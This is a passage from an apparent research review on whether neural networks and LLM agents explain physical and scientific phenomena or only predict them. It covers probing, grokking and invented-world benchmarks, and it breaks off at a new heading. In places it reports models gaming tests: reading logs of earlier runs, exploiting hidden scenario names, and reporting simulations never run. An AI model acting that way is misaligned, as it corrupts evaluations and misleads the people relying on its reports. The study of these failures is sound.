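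Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning and found that its deeper layers had changed most. Information about speed and distance from the star had become harder to read from the network, but information about mass had not. They attributed this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had exactly the mass of the Sun. That explanation fits the Solar System test better than the search for force laws, for which Vafa and colleagues drew star masses from the same range as in the original training.

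Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained other networks on simulated supernovae, but these networks forecast the supernovae badly. With the networks frozen, the researchers could recover little information about the gas's energy (a correlation of about 0.2). Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the networks learned to estimate the energy from the new examples.

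The two groups are partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues ask what a network relies on when it learns a new task, and fine-tuning is a common way to adapt such networks to new uses. Internò and colleagues ask what information the network held beforehand. The network may well have held information about force but not used it when learning the new task.

Even the information Internò and colleagues found was not exactly Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the frozen network's readings gave a term in 1/r² plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass. They also derive a bound implying that a network of this kind that predicts accurately must keep some physical quantities readable, as long as those quantities are not too curved as functions of the state. If so, reading them from the network adds less evidence than it seems to, because the network's accuracy already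 implied that they would be readable.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested how well a similar network of about 109 million parameters transferred to new conditions. They fine-tuned several versions on 25 true forces per orbit and scored each by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The ordinary version averaged 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star and learned how its own representation of each body changes over time averaged 0.544. When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413.

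These figures come from a single training run per version. They also do not test whether the network has learned how force grows with mass, because at any given position the force points towards the star whatever the star's mass. Christou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the strength of the force to further work.

Their forecasts give another example of predictions becoming more accurate but less consistent with physics. Adding a component that computes interactions between pairs of bodies cut the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063. But the drift in angular momentum, which stays constant on a real orbit, rose from 0.454 to 0.608 on their scale.

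### Reading a quantity and using it

Liu et al. and Internò et al. both rely on reading quantities from activations, which shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Suppose one activation, h₁, holds the planet's next position and another, h₂, holds the force. If the network's output is h₁, a probe can read the force perfectly from h₂, but setting h₂ to zero will not change any prediction.

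The problem is harder to spot in real networks because physical quantities are related. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the planet's position determines the force per unit of mass. A probe may therefore recover something close to the force from a network that stores positions in enough detail, even if the network never calculates the force. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can read several descriptions of the state, it cannot show which one the network is using. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information.

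Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by altering the corresponding activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic's researchers did this by replacing a language model's activations for Texas with those for California.

The same method could test the two-position network of Liu and colleagues. In their units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the network uses the force the probe reads, doubling that force should move the next predicted position 0.04 closer to the sun. If the prediction doesn't change, the network is probably calculating its answer some other way. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues made such a change.

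*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) altered activations in networks that generate video. It added noise to each of the 30 blocks of one network in turn and measured the effect on the physical plausibility of 180 scenes. Noise in the early blocks had the strongest effect, but noise in later blocks also affected plausibility. The blocks from which physics is easiest to read are not necessarily the ones where disruption has the largest effect.

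A large change to a network's activations can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the output changes only because the network is broken. Researchers should therefore compare the result with that of random changes. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the network wasn't using the original activations, because another part of the network may have compensated.

### Addition as rotation

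The best-established test of this kind uses arithmetic rather than physics. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17. This is modular addition, which works like a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and held out the rest.

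Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned each number into an angle. On a circle with 113 equal steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 60 is at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0. Adding the angles gives 414.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. This is the remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113. The network didn't need a separate rule for remainders because each full turn of the circle subtracts 113 from the sum.

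To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the two inputs and k is the number of times that the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, however, the candidate next to the right answer scores 0.998, which makes mistakes likely. The network avoided this by adding the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

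The network's weights and activations showed the repeating patterns expected under this account, and a sum of the five cosines reproduced 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The strongest evidence came from altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it.

At first the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose steeply to nearly 100 per cent. Measurements based on the five frequencies showed that the rotation method had been developing gradually before the rise, while the memorised answers still interfered with the network's output. So for part of the training, held-out accuracy did not reveal the general method already present in the network.

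Later work supports the finding that the network uses rotations, but researchers disagree about how it combines them. Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that some networks add the angles (the "clock" method), while others add points on the circle as vectors (the "pizza" method). In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, along with many others. In the first layer after the two inputs are combined, the supposed clock networks had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally.

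A formula can closely match a network's activations without describing the method the network uses, just as a model can closely fit orbits without explaining them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed artificial examples of both methods, and the formulas for each method accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the example of the other. It also compared removing the important frequencies with removing the same number at random, so that general damage would not be mistaken for evidence that the network used those frequencies.

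The frequencies a network uses depend partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them, in a simpler type of network, to the random values that training starts from. Two networks can therefore use the same general method with different frequencies, so a tester should look for the method rather than a particular set of frequencies.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rotation method as a principle that the network learned. This seems fair, since the method accounts for every answer and works for pairs absent from the training data. But the network could not state the principle. Researchers worked it out using mathematics they already knew, on a task far simpler than most scientific problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own study has the same limit, since a probe can find only a quantity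 that somebody has thought to look for.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training an orbit-predicting network to also state its own rule as a formula or program. The training would reward a rule that reproduces the network's predictions. They add that the rule must be simpler than the network, since otherwise it would only restate the network. They have not yet tried this on orbits. A network that continues ellipses could satisfy the requirement by stating Kepler's laws.

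## Experiments in invented worlds

A language model that derives Kepler's laws from Newton's may just be repeating a textbook. Researchers can avoid this by testing the model in a simulated world whose laws they invented. No book contains these laws, but the researchers know them and can check the model's account against them. The model also chooses its own experiments, such as where to release a particle or how strongly to charge it.

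### DiscoverPhysics

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 worlds of moving particles. In one, the force fades exponentially with distance. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The researchers published 11 of the worlds and kept the other 11 private.

A model has up to 16 rounds to investigate a world. In each round it can release particles with positions, velocities and charges of its choice, and request their locations at particular times. The simulator adds a little noise to the locations it returns. The model can also propose a formula and have a program fit the constants.

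The model finally submits a program that predicts motion and a short written explanation. The program's error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions of held-out particles, divided by the variance of those particles' positions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against a rubric experts wrote for that world. For full marks in the world with the fading force, the explanation must state that the force fades exponentially, give a roughly correct length scale for the fading, and identify the roles of the two properties the model can adjust. An explanation based on an ordinary power law gets at most 0.6. A run passes if the error is below 0.1 and the explanation scores at least 0.9.

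Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models, with five runs per world. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Mean explanation score | Typical error | Runs passed | Worlds passed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
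| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with an error five times smaller than Claude Opus 4.7's, but this gave it no advantage in explanation. Claude had the highest explanation score, 0.61 to GPT-5.5's 0.59, though the difference is within the margin of error and doesn't show that Claude explains better.

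Counts of individual runs are stronger evidence that a system can predict well without explaining well. GPT-5.5 met the error threshold in 35 of its 55 runs on the 11 public worlds, but only about 24 of its 110 runs across all 22 worlds passed. At least 11 runs therefore predicted well enough to pass but did not explain well enough, although some may have missed only a numerical detail.

In a world with an inverse-square force, by contrast, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the force correctly but failed on prediction. One held-out particle heads straight through the source, where the force grows without limit, and the submitted programs handled this badly. One program predicted that the particle would end up far outside the region.

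### A force that changes direction

In one of the public worlds, a fixed particle acts on a moving one. The moving particle's acceleration towards the fixed one is

a = 0.8 × (p₁ / p₂) × cos(πt/2) / r

where p₁ is the strength of the source, p₂ is the moving particle's inertia, r is the distance between them and t is the time. The cosine starts at 1, reaches 0 at time 1 and −1 at time 2. The pull therefore turns into a push and back again every four units of time.

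Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in one run and failed in another that differed only in its random seed. In the successful run, the first measurements showed the particles' velocities oscillating. The model requested measurements over much longer times, concluded that the force depends on time, checked this with a fit, and submitted the law after four rounds.

In the failed run, the model inferred a steady 1/r force from the particles' early motion and then measured at shorter and shorter times. At time 0.1, for example, the cosine is still 0.988, so the force has changed by only about 1 per cent, too little to detect through the noise. The new measurements gave the model no reason to doubt the steady force, so it submitted that law with 11 rounds unused. Like Kepler's rule, the law fit all the data but left out something that hardly varied in them.

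### Chosen and random experiments

Wiemann and colleagues also ran tests in which the simulator picked the particles' starting positions at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments, while the open-source models did about equally well either way. Claude's explanations kept improving with more rounds, but GPT-5.5's stopped improving after four rounds, even though its error kept falling. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

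In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) later gave GPT-5.5 software that tracks several causal hypotheses at once. Before each experiment, the software generates a prediction from every hypothesis, and the model picks an experiment on which the predictions differ most. With this help, GPT-5.5 passed 64 per cent of worlds at least once in five runs, compared with 27 per cent without it. Its mean explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.75. When the experiments were chosen at random, the score fell to 0.47, even with the rest of the software in place.

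The pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh, so they probably cover only the public worlds and are not comparable with the table above. But the comparison within the study shows that a low score may reflect how a model organises its work as much as what it can work out. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with three other models. Keeping a running record of hypotheses and evidence cut the error on DiscoverPhysics by up to 94 per cent compared with the best alternative method.

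In the world with the fading force, Zhao and colleagues' system began with a 1/r force, then added the fading, and finally weakened the force at very short distances. They compare this last step to a model from nuclear physics. But the simulator weakens forces at short range to avoid numerical errors, so the system may have discovered a feature of the software.

The strongest models had the most trouble with things they could not observe. In the world with ten invisible particles, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed hidden sources in any run. Claude made the visible particles pull harder, and GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre or made the visible particles follow fixed paths. Newton postulated something unobserved when he introduced mass, a step BACON.1 could not take.

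### Altered textbook laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the operators or exponents of 12 real laws to make 108 new ones. Each new law appears in three settings, which gives 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model measures the law's output directly. In the others, the law is one step in a longer calculation, and the model receives the other steps but can measure only the final results. The main score is the share of submitted formulas that have the right form, whatever the values of their constants.

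GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 72.9 per cent of tasks. Its rate was 92.4 per cent for the easiest laws in the simplest setting and 29.9 per cent for the hardest laws in the most complex one. Random noise of only 0.0001 lowered a smaller model's success rate by 13 to 15 per cent. As Zheng and colleagues increased the noise to 0.1, the smaller model found the right form less and less often, but its prediction error stayed fairly stable.

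Access to a programming tool helped weak models and slightly hurt strong ones, lowering GPT-5's score to 69.6 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models used the tool to fit a good-enough formula and then stopped looking for a better one.

Recall may still help with laws of this kind. Suppose gravity is altered to weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. A model that recalls the general form of Newton's law needs to find only the exponent. If quadrupling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, the exponent is 1.5, because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. Wiemann and colleagues criticise NewtonBench for keeping the original family of formulas. They designed their own worlds to depart further from textbooks.

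*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester decide how much prior knowledge to give a model about each problem. According to Wiemann and colleagues, it has 97 problems, and in each the model has to find a formula relating variables that it can set. If a model solves a problem only when it has the full description, it was probably relying on physics it already knew.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured the effect of recall directly. They tested whether 14 models could write down the published formula for each of 118 problems from current research, given a list of the variables. For each problem, they then added new terms to a published formula and let the models query a simulator that followed the altered law.

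| | Formulas that every model could recall | Formulas that no model could recall |
|---|---|---|
| Models recover at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Models recover the complete altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Recall helped models find the familiar part of a law but not the new part. GPT-6, the best performer, recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of all problems and in 39 per cent of the problems whose published formula no model could recall. That is much better evidence of an ability to explain than a high score on textbook laws.

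Huang and colleagues also had the models fit formulas to real data for the same problems. They compared how well each formula fitted held-out data with how well it met scientific requirements from the literature. When two models' formulas differed in how well they fitted the same data, the one that fitted better also scored higher on the requirements only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In one nuclear-physics problem, the formula that fitted best contained a peak that does not exist.

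### Hidden rules and misleading survivors

ARIA, a British research funding agency, built Albert, a system in which language models divide the work of proposing hypotheses, choosing between them and running experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test of Albert in five worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments.

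GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In each of the other three worlds, neither system found more than three of the five rules. The scoring is lenient, because ARIA counts only the best of three runs and does not penalise false rules. A system could list dozens of guesses and get full marks if the true rules were among them, so the score doesn't show whether it knows which of its rules are correct.

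*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on data designed to mislead. A model designs drones by deciding how much armour to give each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits a final design and a report explaining it. The researchers test the design on 1,000 drones and have language models grade the report.

MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the work, explains one of the traps in *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026). A drone's working antenna sends out a signal that attracts the enemy, so drones whose antennas break in a storm are more likely to survive, and the best design leaves the antenna weak. But the model can inspect only drones that return, and most of these have damaged antennas, which wrongly suggests that antennas need more armour.

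Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, averaged 68.0 per cent survival across 14 scenarios. The best possible designs achieve 78 to 85 per cent, and armour chosen at random achieves 52.0 per cent. Only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. In one family of scenarios, two runs found near-optimal designs by trial and error, but neither run's report earned any credit for identifying the cause.

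The rare reports that identified causes came with designs that held up better in the final test. Chen and colleagues looked at runs in which 75 to 85 per cent of drones survived the small test batches. In the final test, survival rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points if the report had met all the criteria for causal reasoning, and fell by an average of 4.5 points otherwise.

Even in an invented world, a model can find the answers if they leak. Some of Albert's models read the logs of earlier runs until ARIA blocked access. In CausalGame, some models found the hidden name of the scenario, which contained hints such as "trap". Survival rates in those trials were 18.5 points higher on average than when the researchers removed the name.

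### Worlds without an assignment

In all these tests, the model is told that there is something to discover. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead put models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and invited them to explore. Fourteen scenes have one altered law each, and a fifteenth follows ordinary physics. To count as a discovery, a report must state the altered law correctly and support its claims with recorded experiments.

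In one scene shown to GPT-6 Astra, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. These collisions would look the same either way. Two red balls, however, should stay red if balls exchange colours and turn blue if they flip, so the model collided two red balls, and they stayed red.

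GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of runs on the altered scenes, and the other 11 models made none. Its experiments supported 97.6 per cent of its reports, but only 19.0 per cent stated the whole law. In one scene, it showed that certain red balls attract each other but not how the attraction depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7 per cent of runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support.

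When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent, so part of the difficulty is noticing what needs explaining. In the ordinary scene, where no new law was needed, the judge rejected 36.1 per cent of the models' reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations.

### How far to trust the graders

Language models grade most of these explanations, and they are more reliable on narrow questions. NewtonBench's judge decides whether two formulas are equivalent, and it agreed with human experts 98.3 per cent of the time. CausalGame's three judges agreed only moderately about causal reasoning. DiscoverPhysics relies on one judge, a Claude model that also grades other Claude models. It gave GPT-5.5 higher scores than Claude Opus 4.7 in tests with two, four and eight rounds, which is some evidence against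 favouritism, but Wiemann and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule it out. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as their judge, and the only model it credited with any discoveries is also from OpenAI.

A rubric can also undervalue a correct answer. In another DiscoverPhysics world, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force and predicted the held-out particles almost perfectly. The judge gave the explanation 0.5 because it had not identified the fractional Laplacian, a modified version of the operator in the usual equation for gravity. In two dimensions, that operator produces a force proportional to

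1 / r^(3 − 2α)

where α is a number that the builder chooses. If α is one half, this is exactly an inverse-square law, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Qwen3.5 estimated 0.16, and the final fit gave 0.17. The world therefore probably uses an α of one half, in which case the model had found the correct force and missed only the equation behind it.

Woodward's account would count that answer as an explanation of the particles' motion, because it gives the right result for any change in their positions or charges. The rubric asks for a deeper law from which the force itself follows, which is closer to Hempel and Oppenheim. The other scores also favour particular accounts:

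| Score | What earns marks | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoverPhysics, error | Correct predictions for particles released in new ways | Woodward's, for the changes tested |
| DiscoverPhysics, explanation | The underlying law and any hidden particles | Deduction from laws, plus mechanisms where parts are hidden |
| NewtonBench and PhysGym, formula | The true equation | Deduction from laws |
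| Albert, rules found | The true rules | Deduction from laws, or causes in the causal world |
| CausalGame, survival | A design that works | None, since trial and error can find one |
| CausalGame, report | The chain of causes behind survival | Mechanisms |
| Yang and colleagues, correctness | A law that gives the right results for every permitted intervention | Woodward's |

The worlds are also very simple. Those in DiscoverPhysics contain at most about 35 particles and have no faulty instruments. People chose every law and decided what the models could measure, so a model that succeeds there has found an explanation among possibilities that its testers could imagine.

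None of these scores measures unification, because a model never has to extend a law from one world to a different kind of phenomenon. They also do not test whether an explanation is hard to vary, because nobody changes its parts to see whether the predictions get worse.

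## Experiments that alter the evidence or examine the reasoning

An agent, meaning a language model that plans its own steps and runs code, can give the accepted answer to a real-world question without using the data provided if it has already learned that answer. Researchers can check whether its conclusion depends on the evidence by altering the evidence and seeing whether the conclusion changes. They can also read the agent's record of its work.

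### Deleting and reversing the evidence

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents on questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell of a sample. The questions came from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published studies. A simple statistic computed from the supplied data could settle 22 of them. Zhang and Li dropped four because the data did not support the official answer, leaving 18.

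They then made edited versions of the data for each question:

- Preserved: they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the right answer unchanged.
- Withdrawn: they removed what the answer rests on, such as a gene or a group of patients.
- Reversed: they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

Recomputing the statistic on every file confirmed that each edit had worked. The agents had no internet access and received the same prompt with every version. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet three conditions:

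- With the original data, the agent gives the right answer.
- With the evidence withdrawn, the agent changes its answer or states that the data do not support one.
- With the evidence reversed, the agent gives the answer that the data now support.

One question is which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and it is highest for PECAM1. Zhang and Li removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1, and reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7.

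| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but states that the data cannot decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| 11 (five agents) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy on this question is therefore 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16. Claude Opus 5.5 found that PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other options are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can select PECAM1 by elimination.

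Across the 18 questions, three Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the data and 83 per cent with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent. Random variation does not explain the drop from 95 to 41 per cent, because answers to the original and preserved versions agreed 98 per cent of the time, as often as answers from two runs on the same data.

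When the evidence was withdrawn, the agents stated that the data could not settle the question in only 35 per cent of runs, and in 84 per cent of those they gave the original answer anyway. This was partly due to the multiple-choice format. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the agents chose it in 57 per cent of these runs and never chose it with the original data. When the evidence was reversed, the agents gave the answer it now supported in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

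The most accurate agents followed the evidence less closely than some others did. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31 per cent, while Haiku 4.5 answered 87 per cent correctly and had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 56 per cent. With only six agents, this pattern could be due to chance. Haiku also gained from sometimes changing its answer without stating that evidence was missing.

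A perfect score would not show that an agent can explain anything, because the questions require it only to name a gene or cell type, not to say why. Answering with the statistic that Zhang and Li used to check their edits would also score 100 per cent. A simple calculation can depend on the evidence, just as an explanation drawn from data must.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent may keep its original answer because it cannot analyse the data or because it remembers the answer. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code. The Claude models could still compare the genes' activity, but could no longer recall what the genes do.

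| Share of runs | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the data | 94% | 91% |
| Right without the data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Met all three conditions | 39% | 69% |

The agents were therefore able to do the analysis, but their prior knowledge seems to have interfered with it. Recall may not fully explain the result, because hiding the names also removes other hints. Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was missing, because agents could still rule out the three remaining genes and choose the fourth.

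*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a single illustrative example in which an agent could not answer from memory, because the museum and founder it read about were invented. After the testers deleted the passage about the founder's birthplace, the agent correctly replied that the evidence did not state it.

### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li prove that no single run can show that an answer depends on the evidence. Any run on the original data, including every step and the final answer, could have come from either of two agents, one that would change its answer if the data were reversed and one that would not. A grader who sees only that run cannot tell the agents apart and must give them the same score.

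This is because dependence on evidence concerns what would have happened if the evidence had been different. Testing it requires intervening to change the evidence, just as somebody had to push the lever to learn whether it drove the pump. The proof applies to any grader who sees only a record of the run, however detailed, but not to researchers who alter the network's activations, since that is also an intervention.

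The record of a run can contain clues to whether the agent followed the evidence. Zhang and Li asked language models to grade runs, giving them the official answer and a shortened record of each run without telling them the data might have been changed. When one of these models compared runs on reversed data, it preferred the run that followed the evidence only about 12 per cent of the time over one that did not, counting ties as half. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the instructions added that an answer must rest on the agent's own analysis.

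### When an expert should distrust the data

A biologist who saw PAX7 apparently marking endothelial cells might reasonably suspect a mistake in the file. Suppose the biologist is 99.99 per cent sure that PECAM1 is the marker and PAX7 is not, and that one dataset in a thousand has the two labels swapped. If π is the initial probability for PECAM1 and ε is the rate of swapped labels, the probability after seeing one reversed dataset is

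πε / [πε + (1 − π)(1 − ε)]

With these invented numbers, the probability is about 91 per cent, so the biologist should keep the original answer. A second, independent dataset with the same pattern would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

Sonnet 5 reasoned somewhat like this biologist about RHO, a gene that is active in the eye's rod cells. After the edit, RHO appeared most active in cone cells. The model concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods". Zhang and Li's measure counts this as a failure to follow the evidence, but the model was right to doubt the data, which had been altered.

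The results with hidden gene names do not rule out this defence, because a sensible expert would also follow the data when there was nothing else to rely on. But the defence covers only some of the failures. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67 per cent of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, where an expert would have less reason for suspicion. A fairer test would reverse several independent datasets, measure how many reversals it takes to change the answer, and give credit for reporting the conflict.

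Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can work out how much evidence should change their probabilities. They invented classes of protein and told each model the initial probabilities and how likely every measurement was for each class, so the correct probabilities could be calculated. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning soon departed from the correct probabilities, and ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's.

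With reasoning switched on, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run, but it came close to the correct probabilities once it could run code. So some models can calculate the right change of belief when given the numbers, but in research they would have to estimate for themselves how often a dataset is wrong.

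### Reading the agents' records

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents use the results they collect. In more than 25,000 runs, they tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on tasks in eight fields. Some tasks required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required working out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the resistors in a circuit.

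For 626 records with written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, changes of hypothesis or commitments to an answer. It also marked which steps bore on which others. Ríos-García and colleagues then searched the labelled records for particular patterns:

- In 68 per cent of records, the agent ignored evidence it had collected.
- In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested.
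- In 26 per cent, it revised a hypothesis after evidence against it.
- In 7 per cent, it checked one hypothesis with several independent tests.

The 68 per cent figure is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems, because the labelling instructions treat every tool output as evidence. An unused list of files therefore counts as ignored evidence just as an unused measurement does. A longer record is also more likely to contain an unused result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and used its tools most, yet it ignored evidence in 81 per cent of its records, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. It was also the most likely to revise its hypotheses after contrary evidence, doing so in 41 per cent of records, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B.

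The 26 per cent is hard to interpret too, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Leaving a contradiction unresolved is a clearer failure, and it appeared in about a quarter of the records from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o and in 8 per cent of those from GPT-OSS-120B.

In one such record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated a spectrum for its candidate, an isopropyl ester, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from only three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations can be wrong.

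A record may also omit reasoning that took place. The labelling model could count only what the text stated, so it would have missed any result an agent used without writing about it. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 records and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them. Their agreement supports the labels as a reading of the text, but the review could not detect unwritten reasoning. The written reasoning may also not reflect what determined the answer.

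Altering the evidence would also help here. A tester could change a supposedly unused result partway through a run and let the agent continue. If the answer changed more often than it does between ordinary repeat runs, the agent was using the result. Ríos-García and colleagues could already restart agents partway through earlier runs, but they used this method to supply steps from earlier successful or failed attempts. On the tasks with something hidden, successful steps helped only when they covered nearly the whole solution.

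The study also tested older models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

### Recording each change of belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) cites these results and presents a protocol that makes an agent record its beliefs as it works. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a written reason. It can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that the result is trustworthy. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. Nobody can overwrite earlier entries.

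Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about why certain compounds prefer one crystal structure to another in a fixed computer model of the forces between atoms. In one run, GPT-5.5 gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It gave a refined version of the mechanism a probability of 0.58, then lowered that to 0.18. A reader can follow the whole sequence in the log.

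They also compared three runs under the protocol with three runs of an agent that made plans but had no such register. The planning agent never recorded a change of belief, while under the protocol 78 per cent of the transitions from evidence led directly to a recorded change. This difference is largely due to the experiment's design, because only the runs under the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs.

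The agent chose the probabilities itself and judged its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested its favourites severely. A tester could reverse the evidence for one of those favourites and check whether the recorded probability falls.

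Yu and colleagues provide better evidence that such records can affect conclusions. They compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with and without a running record of hypotheses on NewtonBench's altered laws. With the record, the model kept a hypothesis despite recognising a conflict in 9.5 per cent of runs, down from 15.7 per cent without it. Claims that the model's own data did not support fell from 25.1 to 19.8 per cent. When the researchers removed only the step that updates beliefs, accuracy on a set of enzyme problems fell from 79.0 to 67.9 per cent.

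Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that the software around a model matters little. In their analysis, it accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two simple software designs, neither of which kept a record of beliefs.

### How human scientists treat awkward results

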